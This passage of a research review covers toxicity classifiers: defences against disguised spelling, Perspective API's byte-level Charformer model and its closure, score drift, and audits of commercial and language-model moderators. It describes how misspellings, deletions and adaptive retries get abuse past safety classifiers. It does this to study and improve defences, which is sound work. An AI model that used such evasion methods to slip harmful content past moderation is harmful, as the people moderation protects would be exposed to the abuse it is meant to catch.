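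Both the limit and the experiments concern different ways of splitting an unchanged string. The misspelling "kiten" is a different string, which no split of "kitten" can produce. A model trained on "kitten" split as "kit" and "ten" might be better at handling "kiten" split as "kit" and "en", but this needs separate testing. Some safety classifiers' outputs also depend on how the tokeniser splits the text, so a similar experiment with harmful content would be worthwhile.

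### Averaging over rewritten versions

Chai and colleagues' framework is based on the fact that someone who disguises a threat still wants the reader to understand it. It uses a Llama language model to rewrite an incoming message several times without changing its meaning. A detector scores the original and every rewrite, and the framework compares the average score with the threshold. Rewrites usually restore normal spelling, so one altered word affects only part of the average.

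They give a lower limit for the chance that the averaged verdict is correct:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) × δ²)

N is the number of rewrites, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and δ is the distance between the expected score and the threshold. If σ and δ are both 0.2, nine rewrites guarantee at least a 90% chance of a correct verdict.

This result requires the scores to vary independently, which is unlikely when the same detector scores ten versions of one message. If each pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, the guarantee in this example would drop to 45%, and no number of rewrites could raise it above 50%. The formula also applies only if the detector usually classifies messages with this meaning correctly, so rewriting can't help with a kind of threat that the detector misses even in plain spelling.

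The main results come from PHEME, a collection of 6,425 tweets about news events. Journalists had labelled each tweet as a rumour or not. The table shows how often four kinds of attack fooled each system, so lower figures are better.

| Defence | Letters | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Several kinds of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT trained on altered text | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
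| Language model cleans the text first | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Averaged rewrites, BERT | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Averaged rewrites, five detectors | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

Most of the benefit came from having a language model rewrite the text at all. Asking it to remove suspected alterations worked nearly as well as averaging several rewrites with BERT, and slightly better against rephrasing. Using five detectors improved results further, especially against the attack that combined several kinds of change.

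The complete system also learns how much weight to give each detector and each rewrite. Chai and colleagues trained it on three of the attacks and tested it on the fourth, which succeeded 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.4% against the best competing system. This test is better evidence than one on familiar attacks, but the fourth attack already existed and nobody had designed it to defeat averaged rewrites.

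The main disadvantage is the amount of computation. Scoring a message and its nine rewrites with five detectors produces 50 scores per message, and the rewriting takes further computation. A platform with billions of posts could probably use this method only on messages already selected by a classifier that needs less computation, and that classifier is likely to miss disguised messages.

### A test on 500 chats

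Yu and colleagues tested altered spelling on BRACE, a classifier for whole conversations. BRACE estimates the topic, looks for signs such as an intention to act or the disclosure of an address, and then assesses the severity and type of harm. Its data consisted of 60,000 dialogues, 47.0% in Chinese and 49.7% in English, with small amounts of Spanish and mixed text.

BRACE's highest published scores, around 0.93 to 0.95, measure how well it sorts dialogues into categories such as gambling and violence. Harmless dialogues also have a category, so these scores don't measure how well it separates harmful dialogues from harmless ones. The spelling test did measure that, using 500 dialogues, and the table gives the F1 scores.

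| Alteration | F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8581 | |
| Characters that sound or look similar | 0.8691 | +0.0110 |
| Half of content words in pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese | 0.8567 | −0.0014 |
| 30% of tokens translated into English | 0.8538 | −0.0043 |
| 50% of tokens translated into English | 0.8538 | −0.0043 |
| 30% of characters deleted | 0.7759 | −0.0822 |

The deletion result is worse than it looks because about 60% of the dialogues in the full collection are harmful. If the sample had the same share, a program that marked every dialogue as harmful would have an F1 score of 0.75. On that assumption, deletion removed about three-quarters of BRACE's advantage over that program, although people would also struggle to read text with so many characters missing.

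The other changes amount to very few verdicts. With 500 dialogues and roughly equal numbers of misses and false alarms, one changed verdict shifts F1 by between 0.0014 and 0.0019. The pinyin result could therefore reflect a net change of one verdict, and the apparent improvement from similar characters could reflect a net gain of six to eight. A net gain of seven could mean that 13 verdicts improved and six got worse, and a split that uneven could easily occur by chance. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error for this test and warn against treating the improvement as a real benefit.

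The effective sample may be smaller than 500 dialogues, because pinyin replacement and translation into English don't change English text. If the 500 dialogues had the same mix of languages as the full collection, about half contained no Chinese to alter, which would make any average change look smaller. This might also help explain why translating 50% of the tokens gave exactly the same score as translating 30%.

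Even a much larger sample wouldn't show that BRACE can withstand an adaptive opponent, someone who tries different changes until one works. These alterations were not chosen for their effect on the verdict, so the test measures average damage. Suppose a random alteration hides a harmful message only 1% of the time. F1 would hardly move, but someone who made 50 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success:

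1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

A person who learns from each failure should do better. The difference can be large, since the most damaging splits in the letter puzzles lowered the ordinary Llama model's performance far more than random splits did. Yu and colleagues ran one program that searches for damaging substitutions, and it succeeded 6% of the time. It replaced words with other words, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well a search for damaging misspellings would work.

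A classifier can also be stable under altered spelling because it relies on a conversation's general subject, which is clear from many words even when a few are misspelled. Such a classifier would tend to flag harmless conversations on the same subject. Yu and colleagues tested for this error with 60 pairs of dialogues. The dialogues in each pair ended with the same message, but earlier messages showed the speaker reporting or opposing something harmful in one and supporting it in the other. Versions of BRACE trained on a smaller set of dialogues classified both dialogues correctly in at most one pair, and they marked between 62% and 70% of the harmless dialogues as harmful. The researchers wrote and labelled the dialogues themselves, so the rates may differ in real conversations.

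## Google's Perspective API: replacing a fixed vocabulary with bytes

Most of the defences in the previous section keep the classifier's tokeniser and change the text or the training. In December 2021, Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, launched a version of its Perspective API that has no tokeniser and instead reads the raw bytes of a comment.

Perspective is a free service that scores comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion. According to Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, it covers 18 languages and gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other kinds of abuse.

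The New York Times has used a moderation tool built on Perspective, according to Jigsaw's *Research*. Discourse, the forum software company, offered a Perspective plug-in that let administrators choose the score at which the forum warned a writer or sent a post to a moderator. Researchers also relied on Perspective. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann et al., 2026) surveys 241 papers that used or studied it and describes it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity.

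### Why Jigsaw gave up the vocabulary

Jigsaw had previously trained separate models for individual languages. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) explains that these suited online comments badly because people mix languages, use emojis and invent words. Outside studies had also already found that deliberate misspellings could get abuse past toxicity classifiers. A fixed subword vocabulary can't adapt to such changes.

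A large vocabulary also uses many of a model's parameters. Jigsaw's strongest in-house alternative was a BERT model with a custom vocabulary of 200,000 entries. Each entry needs an embedding of 768 values, so the embeddings take up about 154 million of the model's 235 million parameters, or roughly two-thirds. A byte has only 256 possible values, so a byte-level model needs only a tiny embedding table and can still process text in any language.

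The disadvantage of using bytes is that the input is longer. A token in mT5, the multilingual language model, covers about 4.1 bytes on average, so a 1,000-byte text has about 244 tokens. All these models are transformers, which compare every position in a text with every other, so each layer makes about 60,000 comparisons for the tokens and a million for the bytes. Jigsaw needed a model that could read bytes without processing each one separately in every layer.

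### How Charformer forms its own pieces

Jigsaw chose Charformer, which Tay and colleagues had designed to learn useful groups of letters during training. Its front end turns a string of bytes into a shorter series of vectors, which are lists of numbers like token embeddings.

The model first looks up a vector for each byte. A convolution then mixes each vector with those of its neighbours, five positions at a time in Jigsaw's version, which gives the model information about letter order.

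Next, the model divides the text separately into blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, and averages the vectors in each block. If a text starts with "kiten", the misspelling of "kitten" from the first section, the letter "t" falls into the blocks "t", "te", "kit" and "kite".

The model gives each block a score, using weights that it learns in training. At each position i, a function called softmax turns the scores s of the four blocks into weights that add up to 1. The weight of the block of size b is:

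P(b, i) = exp(s(b, i)) / [exp(s(1, i)) + exp(s(2, i)) + exp(s(3, i)) + exp(s(4, i))]

The model multiplies each block's vector X by its weight and adds the results:

V(i) = P(1, i) × X(1, i) + P(2, i) × X(2, i) + P(3, i) × X(3, i) + P(4, i) × X(4, i)

A simplified example shows the effect with one value per vector, instead of the 512 in the smaller of Jigsaw's two models, and without the convolution. The values are 5 for "k", 3 for "i", 1 for "t", −1 for "e", 4 for "n" and 0 for a space. Each block's score is the average of its characters' values.

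| Block containing "t" | Average | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 1 | 0.087 |
| te | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| kit | 3 | 3 | 0.644 |
| kite | 2 | 2 | 0.237 |

The weighted sum for "t" is 2.49. Both "kit" and "kite" contribute to it, "kit" the most, whereas a tokeniser would use only one of them.

The last step, pooling, averages neighbouring positions in pairs. The next letter, "e", has a weighted sum of 1.49, so the pair averages 1.99. The same calculation for the third and fourth letters of the correctly spelled "kitten" gives 2.23. With these invented values, the misspelling changes the result only slightly, because both words contain the block "kit". Pooling also halves the length of the text, which reduces the comparisons for 1,000 bytes from a million per layer to 250,000. That is still about four times as many as for mT5's tokens.

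The blocks don't solve every spelling problem. Because "kiten" is one letter shorter than "kitten", every letter after it moves one place, so the blocks in the rest of the sentence contain different groups of letters. Tay and colleagues acknowledge that blocks laid end to end also miss some sequences. Splitting "abcd" into blocks of two gives "ab" and "cd" but not "bc". The convolution reduces this problem by spreading information across block boundaries.

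In the Charformer paper's own tests on toxic comments, switching from subword tokens to bytes improved accuracy more than learning to group the bytes into blocks. On Civil Comments, a T5 model with subword tokens classified 81.2% of comments correctly, a plain byte-level T5 82.8%, and Charformer 83.0%. On Wikipedia comments, the plain byte-level model was slightly more accurate than Charformer (93.2% against 92.7%). The main benefit of the blocks was efficiency. With pooling in pairs, Charformer trained about a third faster and used 37% less memory than the plain byte-level model.

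### Results on Perspective's own traffic

Lees and colleagues first trained their models to fill in missing stretches of text. Half of the training text came from web pages in many languages, and the other half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, including some that websites had sent to Perspective for scoring.

They then trained the models to recognise toxicity, using 38 million labelled records based on live traffic. The test set had another 1.3 million, across 12 languages. Jigsaw had translated comments into several languages to build these sets, so the sets may contain fewer misspellings and less local slang than comments originally written in those languages.

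The table gives the results as AUC-ROC, the measure called AUC in the previous section. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Reads | Parameters | Average | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom BERT | tokens | 235 million | 0.840 | 0.982 | 0.649 |
| mT5, small | tokens | 148 million | 0.878 | 0.969 | 0.881 |
| mT5, base | tokens | 278 million | 0.906 | 0.973 | 0.887 |
| Charformer, smaller | bytes | 102 million | 0.910 | 0.977 | 0.867 |
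| Charformer, larger | bytes | 268 million | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.896 |

The smaller Charformer scored well above the custom BERT on average, but the BERT model did better in English, Indonesian and Portuguese. Most of Perspective's use was in English, where the older version of the service already scored 0.974.

The large average gain over BERT can't be due to bytes alone, because the base mT5 also uses a subword vocabulary and scored only 0.004 below the smaller Charformer. Differences in earlier training probably matter more. The custom BERT was trained mainly on Jigsaw's comments, while mT5 and Charformer were also trained on web pages in about a hundred languages. The clearer advantage of bytes is that Charformer needed little more than a third of mT5's parameters to achieve this result.

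Charformer also did well on comments that mixed languages. On about 32,000 comments with at least a quarter of the text in each of two languages, the smaller version scored 0.876. The base mT5 was again very close, at 0.873, and the custom BERT scored 0.811. The old Perspective scored 0.716, but it had to pass each comment to a single-language model, and it didn't support some of the languages in the test.

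### Altering up to half of the letters

To test altered spelling, Lees and colleagues listed readable substitutes for every letter of the English alphabet. A program then randomly replaced letters in the Civil Comments test set at rates from 0% to 50%, in steps of ten points. It could also delete vowels.

Even the lower rates change many words. At a 10% rate, a six-letter word has a 47% chance of at least one alteration, and at 50% the chance is 98%. People who disguise abuse usually need to change only the offensive words, so the higher rates alter more of the text than most real attempts do.

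The test compared the smaller Charformer with the custom BERT, the small mT5 and the old Perspective. None had extra training on altered text. All four performed about equally well on the original comments and got worse as the rate of alteration increased, but Charformer was best at every rate above zero. Lees and colleagues plot these results without giving the values, so the exact size of Charformer's lead is uncertain.

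They also trained two of the models further on comments with 30% of the letters altered. Charformer recovered fully, with an AUC of 0.860. The small mT5 reached 0.845, which was 0.021 below its score on unaltered text. Training on altered examples could therefore repair most of the damage, with or without a tokeniser. This fits what Kurita and colleagues concluded from ELMo.

Like the test of BRACE, this one used random alterations, so it doesn't measure resistance to an adaptive opponent.

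### Running the model in a public service

Jigsaw launched the larger Charformer on 9 December 2021 for ten languages that Perspective had not supported, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Earlier candidates for these languages had been too inaccurate, too biased or too slow. A single model now served all ten, and Jigsaw's engineers no longer had to match each model version with the right vocabulary.

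The model typically took about 200 milliseconds per request at around 15 requests a second. In a load test, the smaller version took 45 milliseconds at 1,000 requests a second on one of Google's TPU chips.

Much of the speed came from making the network smaller. A plain byte-level T5 with 200 million parameters trained at 18.3 steps a second. Switching to a Charformer with 134 million parameters raised the speed to 26.5. Removing the decoder, which generates text and isn't needed to return a score, raised it to 32.9.

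At launch, English and six other languages stayed on the older models, though English users could try the new model under a separate, experimental label. A website that used the standard English toxicity score therefore didn't immediately get the better resistance to altered spelling that Lees and colleagues had measured on English comments. They planned to move the remaining languages to the new model later.

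### Errors that bytes leave in place

A byte-level model gets more information about spelling, but it learns what counts as toxic from the same labels. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had checked the labels for Perspective's early model, yet users found false positives on comments with identity terms. For the new model, Lees and colleagues again used Dixon and colleagues' counterexample method.

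Charformer, which reads bytes, still had trouble separating toxic sentences from harmless ones that contained certain identity terms. Lees and colleagues tested it on about two million template sentences, half of them toxic, in 12 languages. One measure was the chance that a toxic sentence without a particular identity term scores higher than a harmless sentence with it. Most results were above 0.7, but for some Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" the figure was 0.5 or lower, meaning that a harmless sentence with the word was at least as likely as not to score higher than a toxic sentence without it. Charformer beat the small mT5 on more combinations of language and identity than it lost, so using bytes may have helped a little.

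A second test used real English comments. After further training, Charformer classified 94.2% of all comments correctly, but only 82.6% of comments about the identity group it did worst on. The small mT5 had almost the same gap, with 94.0% and 81.8%.

Raters can be another source of bias, as the studies of dialect showed. In an experiment described on Google Research's page about Lucy Vasserman, one of the new model's designers, three groups of American raters labelled the same comments. One group identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and one as neither. The groups' labels on comments about identity differed by a statistically significant amount. A model trained on one group's labels will learn that group's judgements, whether it processes bytes or words from a fixed vocabulary.

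Törnberg, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German text much higher toxicity scores than text in other languages, even when they compared translations.

Abuse in ordinary words is also hard to detect. On a test of veiled insults and other subtle abuse, the smaller Charformer scored an AUC of 0.604 and the base mT5 0.607, both only somewhat better than guessing. Charformer did much better on hateful messages that used emojis. After training on such messages, it classified 90.0% correctly, compared with 86.8% for the base mT5. A subword vocabulary may handle emojis badly because they are unusual symbols, but a veiled insult can consist of common words that any tokeniser keeps whole.

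Finally, Perspective scores a comment without the conversation around it. "You're going to get what you deserve" could be a threat or congratulations on a promotion. In a study on Jigsaw's research list, raters who saw the previous comment sometimes reversed their verdict, but giving classifiers that context did not seem to improve their performance.

### When the same text gets a new score

Jigsaw improved Perspective by retraining its models, but users could not keep an old version. Most users compare scores with a fixed threshold, so an update can change which comments they flag. If an update lowers every score by 0.15, the AUC stays the same because the comments keep their order. But a comment that used to score 0.60 now scores 0.45, and a forum with a threshold of 0.5 stops flagging it.

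Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much the scores had shifted. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages. Researchers prompt a language model with the first part of each sentence, then have Perspective score the model's continuation. The creators of RealToxicityPrompts had scored the sentences by September 2020 and chosen about 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023.

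| | Scores from 2020 | Scores from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences at 0.75 or above | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46% according to these counts, although the paper's text gives 49%. The counts don't show whether the change removed false positives, added false negatives, or both, and the study doesn't identify which update was responsible. Whatever the cause, papers that labelled prompts toxic in 2020 applied a different standard from those that did so in 2023.

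The changes also affected rankings of language models. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, had scored 37 models for toxicity, but each score dated from when HELM added the model. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved answers in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which altered the rank of 24, though the least toxic models hardly moved. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

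Studies of reducing toxicity in language models had a similar problem. The paper introducing the UDDIA method compared its results with scores copied from a 2021 study. Its main measure took the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt. When the same continuations were rescored a few months later, UDDIA's result dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored all the methods at the same time, UDDIA looked worse relative to its rivals than in the published comparison. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large shift.

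Rescoring only part of the data can also mislead. Researchers often kept the 2020 labels for prompts but used new scores for the continuations, which made language models look less toxic than they did when both sets of scores were new. This is probably because fewer prompts count as toxic under the new scores, and those that do are more toxic and lead to more toxic continuations.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the texts their models produce, record the date of scoring, and score old and new texts together. Benchmark operators could also score a fixed set of sentences each time they add a model. If those scores change, the operators need to rescore the texts from every earlier model.

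### One service as labeller and judge

Relying on Perspective at every stage of building and testing models would cause problems even if the service never changed. Hartmann and colleagues describe how Google and DeepMind used it to filter training text for language models, and how others used its scores as labels to train new toxicity classifiers. Researchers then evaluated the results with Perspective or with benchmarks labelled by it. They often converted its scores to yes-or-no labels at a threshold such as 0.7, sometimes without reporting the threshold.

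If Perspective wrongly marks a friendly sentence in African American English as toxic, a filter based on the score removes the sentence from a language model's training text. A new classifier trained on the score learns the same mistake, and a test based on the score counts that mistake as correct, as happened with the keyword labels described in the section on abuse datasets. But a neural network's errors are harder to notice than those of a word list, which anyone can read.

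Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on a literature review and didn't measure how much the errors grew from one stage to the next. They also point out that Jigsaw published more about its models and their failures than most competitors did. The large amount of criticism is therefore not evidence that Perspective was worse than other services.

### Closure at the end of 2026

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that AI has advanced, demand for a separate toxicity service has fallen, and Jigsaw is turning to other problems. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for new or increased use in February 2026 and won't help users move to another service. Many platforms already have alternatives. Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection* (2026) describes platforms using large language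 models to label training data, detect abuse, review decisions and check their systems for bias.

The closure will make it harder for researchers to account for Perspective's earlier version changes. Until now, they could rescore old texts and compare them with new ones. From January 2027 they won't be able to, and a paper's published scores may be the only ones that exist.

To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The release includes an identifier for each text but not the text itself, so researchers must get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. Researchers can use the archive to look up how Perspective scored a particular sentence at a particular time, but not to score a new sentence or a new misspelling of an old one.

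Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and the instructions it gave to raters. They warn that the obvious replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, was trained on comments that Jigsaw published, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI keeps the same name for the current model in its free moderation service when the model changes. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers use models they can download and keep, record the exact version, and use human labels wherever possible.

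## Audits of commercial moderation services

Websites that used Perspective can switch to moderation services from several large companies, but a good overall score isn't enough reason to choose one. Jigsaw reported an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective on its own test data, yet a classifier can score that high and still fail completely on certain words. Outside researchers look for such failures by sending the services texts chosen to expose them.

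### What an overall score hides

Suppose a website has 1,000 posts, of which 100 contain the term "left-handed". Ninety of those insult left-handed people and ten are friendly. Another ten posts insult them without using the term, and the remaining 890 are harmless. A classifier that flags every post containing "left-handed" has an accuracy of 98%, and its precision and recall are both 90%. But it wrongly flags all ten friendly posts that contain the term and misses all ten insulting posts that avoid it.

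A functional test checks one ability of a program at a time, using inputs with known correct answers. For a moderation service, the inputs are short texts that use the same word with different meanings or express the same meaning in different words.

| Text | Right verdict | Classifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Left-handed people are unbearable. | flag | flag |
| Left-handed people are delightful. | pass | flag |
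| People who write with that hand are unbearable. | flag | pass |

The two sentences with "left-handed" show that the classifier reacts to the term regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. The two with "unbearable" show that it misses the insult when the term is removed. Each sentence is useful only when compared with the other in its pair, because a classifier that flagged nothing would also pass the friendly sentence.

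### HateCheck

Paul Röttger and colleagues applied this method to hate speech in *HateCheck*, following a general proposal for testing language software. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. They chose 29 abilities to test from an initial list of 59. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

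Most of the texts came from templates with a blank for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five trained annotators read each of the 3,901 texts. The researchers removed 173 texts that the annotators disagreed about or that came from the same templates as disputed texts, which left 3,728.

They tested two BERT classifiers, one trained on the Hatebase tweets and one on a larger Twitter collection from 2018. They also tested two commercial services, SiftNinja and the version of Perspective that preceded the byte-level model. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on some of the tests. Counter-speech means replies that oppose hate. Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way.

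| Test | Right verdict | BERT, Hatebase | BERT, 2018 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Neutral mention of a group | harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Praise for a group | harmless | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Counter-speech quoting hate | harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
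| Missing letters | hateful | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Spaces inside words | hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |

Perspective had the best overall accuracy, at 76.6%. The BERT classifiers scored 63.2% and 60.2%, and SiftNinja 33.2%. Because 68.8% of the texts are hateful, a program that marked everything as hateful would have beaten all but Perspective.

Perspective recognised open hatred almost perfectly but flagged most texts that quoted hate to condemn it. It also flagged 96% of sentences that negated hateful statements, such as one saying that no member of a group deserves to die. SiftNinja's 100% scores on mentions and praise are weak evidence of accuracy, since it flagged hardly anything. Its results for reclaimed slurs look like those of a blocklist, because it flagged every text containing any of four slurs and no text containing the fifth.

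On the five spelling tests, Perspective caught between 68% and 89% of the hateful texts. These tests use different sentences from the test of open hatred, so altered spelling may not explain all of the drop in detection.

### Five services and five million queries

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024.

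The texts came from four existing datasets. Civil Comments has fairly long reader comments, and HateXplain has short posts with mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes that posts imply. ToxiGen also contains mostly implied hate, much of it written by a language model. Each cell in the table below gives the false-positive rate, followed by the share of hateful texts the service missed.

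| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

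The last OpenAI figure is doubtful. Half of the ToxiGen texts are hateful, so error rates of 5.6% and 33.2% would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. That accuracy would fit a miss rate of about 54%.

Every service flagged more than 40% of the harmless texts in HateXplain. Amazon, Microsoft and Perspective missed more than half of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, which often contain no slur. The same service can therefore flag too much of one kind of writing and too little of another. Perspective's AUC was 0.972 on Civil Comments, which was published by its developer, Jigsaw, but 0.702 on HateXplain.

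Hartmann and colleagues also compared performance across groups. For each group, they mixed texts about that group with an equal number of random texts from the same dataset and calculated the AUC. These are the results for five of the eight groups on ToxiGen.

| Service | Women | Black people | Disabled people | Jewish people | LGBTQIA+ people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
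| Google | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Microsoft | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Perspective | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

A value below 0.5 is worse than guessing. Google flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Across the datasets, the services tended to flag too much harmless text about black and LGBTQIA+ people. They more often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people, and Microsoft's service had particular trouble detecting it.

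### Measuring dependence on a single word

Differences between groups don't prove that the group's name caused the errors, because the texts about one group may simply be harder to judge. Hartmann and colleagues therefore changed only the name. They paired 34 terms for minority groups and women with terms for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight", and compared the scores:

difference = score with the dominant term − score with the other term

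A negative difference means the minority term raised the score. Averaged over the five services, "Being Jewish is fun" scored 0.40 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, a difference of −0.04. "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21, well below the 0.33 for "Being White is fun".

The researchers made 25,738 such pairs from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. LGBTQIA+ terms raised the score on every service. The mean difference was −0.24 for "gay" and −0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". A gap of 0.24 can push a harmless text over a customer's threshold. Terms for Latin Americans usually lowered the score. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

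A second method estimates how much each word contributed to a verdict. Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure a word's effect by hiding different combinations of the other words and averaging the change in score. Take the two-word text "gay neighbours", with invented scores of 0.10 when both words are hidden, 0.60 for "gay" alone, 0.10 for "neighbours" alone and 0.50 for both:

"gay": [(0.60 − 0.10) + (0.50 − 0.10)] / 2 = 0.45

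"neighbours": [(0.10 − 0.10) + (0.50 − 0.60)] / 2 = −0.05

The two contributions add up to 0.40, the difference between the full text's score and the score with everything hidden. A text of 20 words has about a million combinations of hidden and visible words, so programs estimate the contributions from a sample of them. Even so, this part of the audit took over a million queries, and the requests to Perspective and Microsoft's service ran continuously for two weeks.

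"Gay", "muslim" and "chinese" were among the words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen. Of the 50 most influential groups of words for Google's service, 26 were identity terms. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" contributed to false negatives. The researchers analysed only texts that the services had misjudged, so the results don't show how often the services misjudged texts containing "gay".

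The way the audit counted scores, rather than bias, might explain Google's results. Google's service also returns scores for topics such as health, finance, and religion and belief, and the audit lists these among the categories for hate speech. If the researchers counted a high topic score as a hate verdict, Google would get a false positive for correctly labelling a harmless sentence as being about Judaism or disability. This would fit the words behind its false positives, which included "hindu", "mormon", "weapon" and "tax". Because "Muslim" and "Christian" both concern religion, it would also explain why replacing one with the other made little difference to Google's score, a result that puzzled Hartmann and colleagues.

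Two of the researchers read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and sorted them by type. Neutral sentences with an identity term made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 15% to 20% of those from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, and 6% of Perspective's. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% of each service's false positives. Among the misses, 19% to 28% were implied hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by an unfamiliar or indirect name. Altered spelling accounted for at most 3% of the misses, but this is a poor measure of how well the services resist disguised text, because the datasets were not assembled to test that.

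### Language models as moderators

Later audits added large language models. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3) on about 1.3 million constructed sentences. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful, positive or neutral phrase. Some of the hateful sentences also included a call to act.

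Hateful sentences about Christians received an average score of 0.97 from Mistral's moderation service and 0.59 from Perspective. For "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.42 on OpenAI's service to 0.94 on Mistral's. Part of this disagreement may come from differences in scale. Perspective's toxicity score doesn't measure the same thing as a number that a chatbot gives on request. Two services with different averages can also still flag the same sentences if customers set a suitable threshold for each.

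In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well automated systems recognise reclaimed slurs. They ran Perspective, four other moderation systems and four general language models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community concerned labelled each post. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that called every post reclaimed would be about 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service exceeded that, and only after the prompt had defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

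To correct for lucky agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the community's majority, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. On posts where black speakers reclaimed the slur, every system scored below zero except Llama 3, which scored 0.04. WildGuard flagged all of these posts as harmful, but its developers had designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

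Adding definitions to the prompt helped some models but made Llama 3 worse. ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, improved its F1 score for reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation that it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang therefore attribute the gain mainly to greater leniency, which also raises the risk of missing real abuse.

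The study attributes written explanations to OpenAI's moderation service but elsewhere describes the service as producing scores, so it is unclear how the researchers obtained its answers. The general models in the study are also at least two generations old, and newer ones may do better.

### Other languages

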